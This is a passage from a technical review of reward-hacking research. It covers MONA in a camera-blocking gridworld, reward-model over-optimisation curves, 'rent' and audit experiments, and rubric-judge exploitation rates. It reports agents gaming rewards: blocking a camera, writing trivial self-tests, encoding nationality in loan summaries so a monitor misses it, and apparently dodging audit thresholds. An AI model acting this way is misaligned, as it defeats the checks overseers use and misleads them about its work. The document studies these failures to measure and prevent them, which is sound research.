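| Construction | How the overseer arrives at approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, overseer's policy | Predicts how they would finish the task themselves, and approves actions that would help | Rules out plans that the overseer could not carry out |
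| Predicted value of the action | Judges how useful the action looks, assuming the agent will carry on, without seeing what it does next | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| Delegated prediction | Hands the prediction to a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high reward and not mention that it comes from a hack |
| Simulated outcome, overseer's policy | Finishes the task in a simulator or the real environment, and uses the resulting reward | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack unawares |
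| Simulated outcome, agent's policy | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training, apart from flaws that exist only in the real environment |
| Full outcome | Lets the agent finish the task in the real environment, and computes credit as ordinary training would | Identical to ordinary training |

Farquhar and colleagues expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases. A reward model that scores a chatbot's reply without seeing the rest of the conversation roughly fits this description. A model that learns to score steps from how earlier attempts turned out is harder to classify. It doesn't observe the consequences of the action it is scoring, but it has learned which actions tend to precede high rewards, including rewards that came from hacks. For this reason, they advise against several automatic methods of producing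 step-level scores. They left mapping the whole range in a realistic setting to later work.

### Camera Dropbox

Camera Dropbox is a gridworld, usually four cells by four, with two boxes, a hole in the bottom left corner and a camera pointed at the hole along the bottom row. The designer wants the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for each step, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The episode ends as soon as the camera detects a box entering the hole. An agent can therefore block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first.

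The designer's own reward, which the agent never sees, is 1 for the first box and −1 for every box after it. Suppose the intended behaviour takes 8 steps and the hack takes 25. If both rewards include the step penalty, the intended behaviour earns 0.92 on each, while the hack earns 1.75 on the visible reward and −0.25 on the designer's.

Farquhar and colleagues built oracle approval by computing the best policy under the designer's reward, then the future reward that this policy would collect from every state. In the main experiment they used value iteration, an exact method that lets the experimenter choose how many steps ahead the agent plans. With a one-step horizon, which is MONA, the agent did not learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew.

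With perfect approval, this result is close to guaranteed, because the approval already contains the solution. The runs with imperfect approval are more informative. When the experimenters added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, the agent performed well without hacking at some horizon. But to find that horizon, the experimenters had to count hacks, which they could do only because they knew the designer's reward.

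The safe horizon also depends on how many steps the hack takes. In a variant with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setting. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. Outside a gridworld, nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes.

Farquhar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a neural network trained by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaged over ten trials, ordinary PPO converged on the hack, while MONA converged on the intended behaviour. In another experiment, they applied MONA to a policy that always hacked, and it learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a policy trained from scratch. This is the best evidence in the gridworld that approval itself changes what training favours, because the policy already used the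 hack and so its later good behaviour cannot be explained by a failure to discover it.

### Replacing the oracle with two classifiers

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Heath (2026) trained the same kind of agent on learned approval. The reward comes from two simple logistic classifiers that take the time step, state and action as inputs. One estimates the probability of the intended behaviour and the other estimates the probability of the hack. The agent's reward is the first probability minus the second, so an action with an estimated 70% chance of intended behaviour and 10% chance of hacking gets a reward of 0.6.

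The experimenter needs examples already labelled as hacks to fit the second classifier. In Camera Dropbox, the program supplies these labels. An overseer who cannot recognise a hack could not supply them, so these classifiers have an advantage over most approval models.

Heath varied the type of approval, the horizon, the number of training examples for the classifiers (512 or 2,048), the method for calibrating their probabilities, and the length of training (768, 1,536 or 3,072 steps). The best run with learned approval had a one-step horizon, 512 examples and 1,536 training steps. The figures for ordinary training and oracle approval come from data the MONA team released with its code, not from new runs.

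| Training | Length in steps | Hacking | Intended behaviour | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| Oracle approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Best learned approval | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% | not reported |

None of the runs with learned approval returned to frequent hacking, but the best of them had only about one six-hundredth of the training used for the other two rows. If a step is one move on the board, as is usual in the software Heath used, its 1,536 steps are about 31 full-length episodes. Most configurations were run with only one random seed, and the software can give different results even with the same seed. The 11.9% is the best result of a sweep, so a repeat of that run would probably score somewhat lower.

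### Why zero hacking is ambiguous here

If the three outcomes in the table cover every episode, the agent with learned approval failed in about 88% of episodes. Its average score on the designer's reward was −0.363. If that score includes the penalty of 0.01 per step, an agent that wandered for 50 steps in every episode would score −0.50, and a competent one would score around 0.9.

An agent that cannot do the task is unlikely to manage the hack, which takes more steps and more precise pushing. For example, when Farquhar and colleagues removed approval altogether in the original paper, the agent could solve the task only with a longer horizon. Yet the short-sighted agent hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval did. In this environment, then, we would expect a low rate of hacking with a one-step horizon whether the approval signal is useless or good.

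Heath makes the same point and asks whether the zero comes from MONA constraining the agent or from a signal too weak to train any coherent policy. The preprint describes the result as consistent with under-optimisation and warns that longer training might lead to either competence or hacking.

Dividing hacks by all episodes hides the problem, because failures enlarge the denominator. A better measure is the share of hacks among successful episodes, those in which the agent gets at least one box into the hole. For the ordinary agent, this share is 91.5 out of 99.2, or 92%. Suppose an evaluation of the learned-approval agent covers 100 episodes. About 12 of them succeed, and none is a hack. If the true share were h, the chance of seeing no hacks in 12 successes would be (1 − h)^12. This falls to 5% when h is 0.22, so the 95% upper limit on the share is about 22%. If all 100 episodes had succeeded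 without a hack, the limit would be about 3%.

Twelve successes without a hack are enough to show that this agent does not behave like the fully trained ordinary one, but it could still hack in one success out of five. To bring the upper limit on its hacking rate below 5%, an experimenter would need 59 successes without a hack, or about 500 episodes at this success rate. More episodes would describe this policy more precisely, but they would not show how further training would change it.

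Other runs could distinguish a safe agent from an untrained one. Scoring the policy before any training would take the least compute. If it already puts a single box in the hole in 10% of episodes by wandering about, then 1,536 steps taught it almost nothing. Another run should train an agent on the ordinary reward for 1,536 steps. If that agent does not hack either, the short training explains the zero hacking rate, and learned approval does not. A run of the same length with oracle approval would test whether the classifiers caused the poor performance, which they did if perfect approval teaches the task in 1,536 steps. Heath lists short runs with ordinary reward and with oracle approval among the configurations, but reports no results for them.

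Training with learned approval for about a million steps, over several seeds, would test safety more directly. If intended behaviour rose towards 99.9% and hacking stayed near zero, the classifiers would be good enough for this environment. If hacking rose as the agent became competent, the early hacking rate of zero would have been due to short training. Experimenters could also start from a policy that always hacks, as the MONA team did, and train it on learned approval. A useful signal would replace the hack with the intended behaviour. If the agent stopped hacking but then failed at the task, the signal would be removing its competence rather than redirecting it.

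Farquhar and colleagues ran into a similar problem in an environment they left out of their main results. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed the higher spending limit in half of them. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns to win for almost nothing. The agents tried various forms of collusion before settling on bidding up to their limits, as they also did under MONA. The researchers suspected a fault in the learning set-up. Someone who looked only at the MONA runs would have seen no collusion and might have credited MONA with preventing it.

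### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google, 2024), in two tasks of two steps each. In the first task, the model receives a programming problem and writes ten tests for it, each giving an input and the correct output. It then writes a program, and its reward depends mostly on the share of its own tests that the program passes. Another copy of the model scores each test for validity and correctness, but is not instructed to check whether the tests cover the problem. The experimenters compute the true score with a separate set of thorough tests that they withhold from the model.

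The model was already good at such problems, so the experimenters prompted it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which gave training something to correct. They acknowledge that this probably affected exploration and learning in subtle ways.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the step in which the model wrote the tests. Over ten seeds, ordinary training reached a higher measured reward than MONA but did worse on the held-back tests. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. A small penalty for long programs slightly favoured the hack, because omitting the call to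 that function saves eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward.

Scoring the tests did not stop the ordinary agent because, in the reward, the score for tests counts one-tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose trivial tests raise the share of tests the program passes from 60% to 100%. Ordinary training credits the test-writing step with the extra 0.4. Even if the scorer gave trivial tests a score of zero, the agent would lose only 0.1.

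Filan reasonably objected that MONA should not discourage trivial tests, because a trivial test is correct and should score as well as a thorough one. Lindner replied that MONA would not encourage them either, so the model would keep writing the kinds of tests it wrote before training. He thought the scorer probably also favoured comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness, and said the team had never run a version that rewarded correctness alone. The covariance law supports his first point as long as trivial and thorough tests earn the same average score. But the result then depends on a starting policy that mostly writes reasonable tests, or on a scorer that favours thorough ones, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

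MONA left a single-step hack available in this task. The model could write thorough tests and then a program that checked for each test input and returned the expected output. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary training than under MONA, and that the penalty for long programs limited it.

### Loan decisions and a monitor

In the other language-model task, the model summarises a synthetic loan application, then accepts or rejects the loan after reading only its own summary. The designer does not want nationality to influence the decision, and a second model penalises the summary if it mentions or alludes to nationality.

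The experimenters built the data so that an agent earns less reward if it ignores nationality. They marked applicants whose income exceeded their expenses for acceptance and the rest for rejection, and reversed 30% of these labels at random. They then gave every applicant now marked for acceptance one nationality and everyone else another. Cash flow therefore predicts the label 70% of the time, while nationality always predicts it. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best agent that ignores nationality averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Any agent that reliably does better must be using nationality.

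Over five seeds, the MONA agent reached a reward of about 0.4, and the ordinary agent scored clearly higher. The monitor gave both almost no penalty, less than 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. Farquhar and colleagues then changed only the nationality on each application and ran the agents again. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply, while the MONA agent's barely moved. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through the wording of its summaries without naming it. The monitor alone would have put both agents' hacking rate at about zero. The experimenters could tell the agents apart because they knew the highest score an agent could get honestly and could change one fact at a time.

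The penalty may not have taught the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the experimenters accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality. The outcome hardly changed. The ordinary agent still used nationality in its decisions and still did not mention it in its summaries.

Farquhar and colleagues think the model tended not to mention nationality even before this training. Training has little effect on behaviour that almost never occurs, so the monitor's score would have made little difference whether it rewarded or penalised mentioning it. The task therefore shows that outcome reward can produce concealed reasoning that a monitor misses, but it provides little evidence that pressure from the monitor caused the concealment.

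### Approval from a frozen model's decisions

In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker and used the reward for that copy's decision as approval, instead of asking a model to judge the summary. This corresponds to the fourth construction in their list, with the frozen model as the overseer. The method looks reasonable because the agent cannot coordinate with its later self.

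Hacking returned even though training still optimized only one step ahead. The agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide according to nationality, and changing the nationality on the applications again changed the decisions. The frozen model was responding only to the wording of the summaries and was not colluding with the agent.

If a summary can steer a decision-maker that has learned nothing, the hack under ordinary training may need only one step. To check, Farquhar and colleagues gave a frozen model the ordinary agent's summaries from different points in training and compared its reward with the agent's. Early on, the frozen model did nearly as well as the agent, so the summaries worked on any similar model. Later the gap widened, which they interpret as the agent learning to coordinate the two steps. But such a gap can also have other causes. The MONA agent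 earned about twice as much as a frozen model that read its summaries, without using nationality at all, because it had learned to make better loan decisions.

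## Training runs with preference-trained reward models

Experimenters studying training on reward models often use a large reward model as the reference reward. They use it to label pairs of answers, fit a smaller reward model, the proxy, to those labels, and train a policy on the proxy. The large model also scores the policy's answers during training, but the policy never receives those scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, used this design in 2022 because collecting enough human comparisons was too expensive.

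With this design, experimenters can generate as many labels as they like and check any answer at any point in training, but they must define the designer's aim as whatever the large model scores highly.

### Two curves for over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues used a reference model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. The reference model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They optimised against each proxy using both reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

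With both methods, the reference score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the reference score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d·(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(a − b·log d)

R is the average reference score minus the starting policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, a is the initial gain per unit of distance. For reinforcement learning, a is the score at d = 1, and the formula cannot hold very close to zero, where its slope is infinite. In both, b sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The paper writes b as β, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.

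Suppose a is 1 and b is 0.2 for best-of-n. The reference score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers, and returns to its starting level when d reaches 5. It equals 1.0 at both d = 1.4 and d = 3.6, so an evaluator who knows only that score cannot tell a policy that stopped early from one that is well past the peak. The proxy score or the distance would distinguish them.

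Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it predicted the result when they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so policies could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. Proxies fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. In a comparison of just two policy sizes, the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its reference score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and reference was about the same.

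They also found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n to make the same progress. KL divergence is therefore a poor measure of optimisation pressure for comparing different methods. A KL penalty had the same effect on the reference score as stopping early, because the score depended only on how far the policy had moved. They warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

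### Later tests of the curves

Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4, used as the reference, preferred the policy's answers to human-written ones. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation can therefore occur without a separate reward model.

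Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one, based on a model in which the reference rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits apply:

- A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K from its starting point can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).
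- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about the rest. The best of 2M random draws lies about σ√(2·log 2M) above the average.

The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, log M or K. Moving the policy further than about log M doesn't help. Data also has steeply diminishing returns, since by this rule doubling the gain available from 1,000 comparisons would take roughly a trillion.

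Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reference, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak reference score and log M for 99.0%, a difference too small to favor either. √M and M accounted for only 80% and 57%. The rule also held when they added realistic noise that reversed about a third of the labels. But they only selected or reweighted answers from the starting policy and never trained a policy, so the experiments do not show whether the same limit applies to reinforcement learning.

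### Rent

A falling reference score is an obvious warning, but in newer experiments that use a KL penalty, the reference score often just stops rising while the proxy reward continues to rise. Researchers then have to work out how much of the continuing rise is real. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) borrows the term "rent" from economics and defines it as an answer's proxy score minus its reference score. To make the two scores comparable, the paper expresses both in standard deviations, measured on answers from the starting policies. An answer that scores 1.5 on the proxy and 0.9 on the reference has a rent of 0.6.

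They also calculate a capture index, the share of the gain in proxy reward that the reference does not confirm:

capture index = 1 − (gain in reference reward / gain in proxy reward)

If training raises the proxy score by 2 and the reference score by 1.2, the index is 0.4. An index above 1 means that quality has fallen.

Wang and colleagues trained two small policies, based on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, each against two proxy reward models built on the same two base models. The reference score was the average from two reward models with about 8 billion parameters each. After 600 steps, the capture index was 0.41 and 0.43 for the Qwen policies, and 0.61 and 0.66 for the Llama policies. The reference score levelled off and fell at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. This fits the earlier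 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, because a policy held near its starting point may never move far enough for quality to fall.

Rent includes more than reward hacking. The proxies correlated with the reference at about 0.71. If both scores were normally distributed, picking answers one standard deviation higher on the proxy would raise the reference by 0.71 standard deviations, giving a capture index of 0.29 without any exploit. Best-of-n selection gave similar values, between 0.24 and 0.37, at a KL divergence of 4. The capture index is therefore best treated as an upper estimate of the damage from exploitation, and best-of-n selection gives a rough estimate of what the index would be without exploitation.

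Wang and colleagues tested what the policies had learned by asking them about 300 non-existent studies, laws, novels and towns, and by asking 300 ordinary factual questions. An honest answer about a non-existent item is that the model cannot verify it.

| Policy | Invented details about non-existent items | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
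| Qwen, trained on the Qwen proxy | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained on the Qwen proxy | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained on the Llama proxy | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained on the Llama proxy | 30% | 98% |

Neither proxy could check facts. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama proxy to responses that appeared diligent, such as those explaining how to look up the answer. Both policies trained on the Llama proxy largely stopped answering the factual questions, and the Llama policy answered only 2% of them correctly. An evaluator who counted only fabrications would miss this and conclude that the proxy had made both policies much safer. Their low fabrication rate, like the undertrained gridworld agent's low rate of bad behaviour, partly reflected a failure to do the task.

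Easily counted features account for at most half of the rent that training added. When the researchers deleted formatting, summaries, disclaimers and similar elements by rule and rescored the answers, 6% to 30% of the added rent disappeared. Response length was associated with another 14% to 30%, although this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting.

These policies are small, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, but there is some evidence that one of the behaviours also occurs in larger models. In three public model series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of answers with formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training. It then stayed flat in a final stage that used no reward model.

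### Planting prices in a reward model

Developers who notice a problem like this usually edit the reward model and train again. Wang and colleagues, a team made up of the same four researchers and one other, tested whether the covariance law can forecast the result from answers collected before the new run. They changed how much the score drops when each of four features is deleted: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources.

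To change how much the reward model favored a feature, the researchers built about 600 pairs for each feature, each containing an answer and a copy without that feature. They then retrained the model to reproduce a chosen score gap between the two. For example, if the original model scored an answer with headers 0.5 above its copy, they increased the reward for headers by adding 4 to the gap, making the target 4.5. Since retraining can change a reward model in unplanned ways, they also trained a placebo model on the same pairs with the original gaps as targets, so that it differed from the treated models only in the labels.

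Eight treated reward models covered half of the 16 possible combinations of higher and lower rewards for the features, chosen so that the researchers could estimate each feature's effect separately. Resource lists appeared in only 3% of answers and could hardly become rarer, so the researchers either raised the reward for them or left it unchanged. They started from six parent policies, trained for 600 steps on the original proxy, and trained each for another 50 steps on the placebo. They then continued training each policy for 200 steps in separate runs on the placebo and each of the eight treated models, which made 54 runs.

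Before these runs, they sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts from every parent model and scored them with all the reward models. The covariance forecast for a feature uses that feature's covariance with the change in score. An alternative forecast combines the measured change in the weight the reward gives each feature with the covariances among the features. The two forecasts would agree if the reward were a weighted sum of the listed features.

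Answers grew so long that 48% hit the 1,024-token limit in the edit that raised the reward for summaries, and 30% did in the edit that lowered the reward for headers. The researchers excluded both edits from the main analysis under a rule fixed in advance. The remaining six edits and four features gave 24 changes to forecast, and for 20 of them the forecast direction was the same at all six parents.

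Both forecasts correctly predicted all 20 directions of change. After 200 steps, the covariance forecast explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length, and the rival forecast explained 50%. Nearly all of the difference came from length, where the covariance forecast explained 84% and the rival 7%. When the reward per header rose, long answers with many headers also earned more reward, and a list of directly rewarded features misses this effect. The figures above exclude the two edits with runaway length. This exclusion did not favour the covariance forecast, which explained 83% with all eight edits included, compared with 15% for the rival.

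The 82% overstates how predictable the size of the changes was, because the researchers fitted one multiplier per feature after seeing the results. In a stricter test, they fixed the multipliers beforehand and replaced the proxy with real upgrades, which were reward models fitted to more data or based on Llama. The forecast got all seven stable directions right and explained 66% of the change. With GRPO, a training algorithm that divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores in its group, it got all 22 stable directions right and explained 75%, against 55% for the rival. The rival did better in one unplanned comparison, which left out length and used a single multiplier for all four features.

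### Edits that look best after 30 steps

The researchers also forecast the change in rent from its covariance with the change in score. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits in nearly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation had fallen to −0.77. The table shows the change in rent relative to the placebo, in standard deviations.

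| Change in prices | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|
| Headers and summaries up, list markers down | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers and resource lists up, list markers and summaries down | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four up | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers and list markers up, summaries down | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| Headers, list markers and summaries down | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| List markers and resource lists up, headers and summaries down | −0.029 | 0.232 |

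The edit in the last row reduced rent most after 30 steps and increased it most after 200. Its effect on the reference score went from a gain of 0.01 standard deviations to a loss of 0.22. A developer who used a 30-step run to choose an approval model would have picked the one that was worst of the six after 200 steps. The observed rankings at 30 and 200 steps also had a correlation of −0.77, so the reversal was not a forecasting error.

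The forecast's correlation with the observed ranking was positive early and negative late at all six parents. The reversal also appeared under GRPO and in a repeat where all the reward models began with the same spread of scores. The early differences are small, but this consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation.

The features the researchers counted did not account for the late rise in rent. The researchers estimated how much rent was associated with each of the four features (headers, lists, summaries and links) and with length, then applied those estimates to the changes in the policies. This predicted an average fall of 0.011 standard deviations, but rent rose by 0.118. An evaluator who tracked only those features and length would have reported a slight improvement.

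Rent fell under all three real upgrades. After both 30 and 200 steps, it had fallen most under the Qwen model fitted to 80,000 pairs and least under the Llama model, so a 30-step run would have been enough to pick the right replacement. None of the upgrades lowered the reward for headers, and the researchers suspect that this matters. Parent answers contained about 16 headers or bold phrases each, and in the main analysis the policies moved furthest from their starting point when the reward for headers fell.

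In a follow-up that raised and lowered the reward for formatting by equal amounts, the policies again moved further from their starting point when the reward was lowered, but their reference scores did not fall correspondingly, so the cause of the reversal remains uncertain. When the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps of training with the lower reward, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled at one strength of the KL penalty and changed sign at another. They recommend tracking the distance from the starting policy and repeating the calculation at checkpoints. Neither check would predict which edits will reverse, so a long run remains the safer comparison for an edit that lowers the reward for a common feature.

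The strength of the KL penalty, β, also roughly predicts how far a policy will move. In theory, quadrupling β should cut the policy's final response to a change in reward to a quarter, but in runs of 400 steps the response fell only to about half. This suggests that training itself limits movement, as if the penalty were larger than its stated value.

### Audits, ensembles and length penalties

Developers can check some of the answers against the reference during training instead of editing the proxy. In the rent study, Wang and colleagues audited each answer with probability p. An audited answer received its reference score instead of its proxy score, minus a fine of F times any rent above a tolerance. They varied p and F but kept pF at 1, so the expected fine for a given excess stayed the same.

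Suppose an answer scores 2.0 on the proxy and 0.8 on the reference, a rent of 1.2, and the tolerance is 0.7. With p = 20% and F = 5, the answer gets a reward of 0.8 − 2.5 = −1.7 if audited. With p = 2% and F = 50, it gets 0.8 − 25 = −24.2. The average fine is 0.5 in both cases, but in the second a few extreme scores dominate the training updates.

The reference was no longer neutral because it was now used in training. The researchers therefore used two separate language-model judges to compare the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

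| Training of the Qwen policy on the Qwen proxy | Win rate over the starting policy | Capture index |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Audit 2% of answers, F = 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Audit 5%, F = 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Audit 20%, F = 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Targeted audits, F = 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Reference score for every answer | 75.7% | −0.26 |

Frequent, mild audits improved quality more than rare, severe ones. The second row shows how a measurement becomes unreliable once it is used in training. Rare audits halved the capture index, but the judges saw almost no improvement in quality.

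Targeted audits checked answers that scored much higher under the training proxy than under a proxy from another model family. They had the highest win rate of the partial audits, but they checked 8.2% of answers instead of the planned 5%, and per audit they were no more effective than random audits. A small excess of answers fell just below the threshold that triggered an audit, as one would expect if the policy were learning to avoid audits. Random audits, which have no threshold, showed almost no excess, but the interval for the difference just includes zero.

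Two more familiar repairs did worse than no repair. The first was an ensemble, which combines several reward models in the hope that their errors differ. Wang and colleagues rewarded the lower score from two proxies of different families, and the win rate fell to 61.4%, with answers averaging 728 tokens. The second, a length penalty, brought answers down to 152 tokens and the win rate to 60.4%. Each result comes from two runs with a single setting, so neither rules out better versions of these methods. Coste and colleagues had earlier found that ensembles help against over-optimisation, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Taking the lower score doesn't help when both models make the same error, and neither of these proxies could check facts.

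Length corrections also gave disappointing results in methods that don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a length correction changed the balance between win rate and KL divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

A repair can also reduce rent without improving the answers. Wang and colleagues applied their forecast retrospectively to 13 of the repairs in the rent study, including audits, length penalties and the ensemble. The forecast's ranking of the repairs by their effect on rent at step 100 had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ranking, but the correlation was only 0.40 for their effect on the reference score. Rent falls whenever the proxy score falls faster than the reference score, so a developer who judges repairs by rent alone may choose one that makes the answers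 worse.

Fitting the proxy to more comparisons had a clearer benefit. In the rent study, with best-of-64 sampling, the capture index fell from 0.42 when the proxy was fitted to 5,000 pairs to 0.25 with 20,000 and 0.17 with 80,000. Choosing a proxy from a different model family than the policy made little difference. Proxies scored answers from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but this bias did not grow as the policy trained.

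### Errors that the reference shares

All these measurements treat the reference as correct. In the rent study, the same two reference models labelled the training pairs and later measured the damage, so the study would not count any error the proxy inherited from them. The two models belong to one series and agreed on 91% of test pairs. Judges from an unrelated family agreed with them on about 86%, which supports the reference as a general measure of quality but leaves about one pair in seven in dispute. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their design also does not measure the gap between the labels and what people want.

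The raters' condition may be one source of that gap. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, such as ones that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. They have not measured the effect, and most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing answers.

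They calculate how such a shift would affect the policy. Suppose raters are under strain for 20% of comparisons and are then 15 percentage points more likely to choose the supportive answer. If they would otherwise choose the two answers equally often, they choose the supportive one in 53% of all comparisons. A reward model that fits this exactly scores it log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, higher. If the initial policy was equally likely to give either answer, the optimal policy at a KL penalty of β = 0.1 is exp(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3, times as likely to give the supportive answer as the other one.

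Hiring more raters would not remove the shift if they worked under the same conditions. The shift would also be hard to measure precisely, because raters who share conditions provide less independent evidence. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the sample is equivalent to about 48 independent raters. A reference model fitted to the same raters' choices would share the bias and could not reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for the bias by checking whether each rater's choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts. That requires timestamps and rater identities, and public datasets do not reliably include the identities.

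## Training runs scored by language-model judges

A reward model trained on preferences gives an answer a single score, so developers need experiments to find out which features of the answer determined that score. A judge with a rubric scores each criterion separately, and a stronger judge can check those scores one by one. Several groups used this method in 2026 to study reward hacking on open-ended questions, mostly in medicine and science.

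### From criteria to a reward

Each prompt has its own rubric. A criterion with a positive weight describes something the answer should do, and one with a negative weight describes something it should avoid. Once the judge has marked them all, the reward is

(weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight

with all weights counted as positive numbers. Suppose a patient asks the medical assistant about a painkiller, and the rubric has four criteria:

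| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Counts towards the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about blood thinners | 5 | met | 5 |
| States the maximum daily dose | 3 | unmet | 0 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 2 | met | 2 |
| Recommends an antibiotic | −2 | unmet | 2 |

The reward is 9/12, or 0.75. If the judge wrongly credits the answer with stating the dose, the reward rises to 1. If the answer also contains a false claim about kidney damage, the reward stays the same, because no criterion covers it. A policy can learn to exploit both the judge's error and the omission in the rubric, but a more accurate judge corrects only the error.

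### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, designed their training runs to measure the two problems separately. The runs used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from RubricHub, a collection generated by language models. In a sample of 500, the rubrics had about 26 criteria per prompt, and all the weights were positive.

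For both medicine and science, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (7 billion parameters), was trained once against a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once against a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On answers from the untrained policy, the weak judge agreed with the majority of a reference panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both domains but cost much more to run.

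The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The reference reward used the panel's unanimous judgement on each criterion, with the same rubric and weights as the proxy reward. A gap between the two rewards therefore comes from differences in how the judges applied the rubric.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's answers at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as unmet at one checkpoint and met at the next. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

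If the training judge credits ten new criteria of equal weight and all three panel members reject four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. If two of the three members also reject another two criteria, the rate is still 40%, because only unanimous rejections count. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe their rates as lower bounds, which holds as long as the unanimous rejections are correct.

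| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, most of the new credits at the end of training were rejected by the whole panel. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the same judge, showed a similar pattern. In both, this share began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, although the larger policies earned higher reference rewards.

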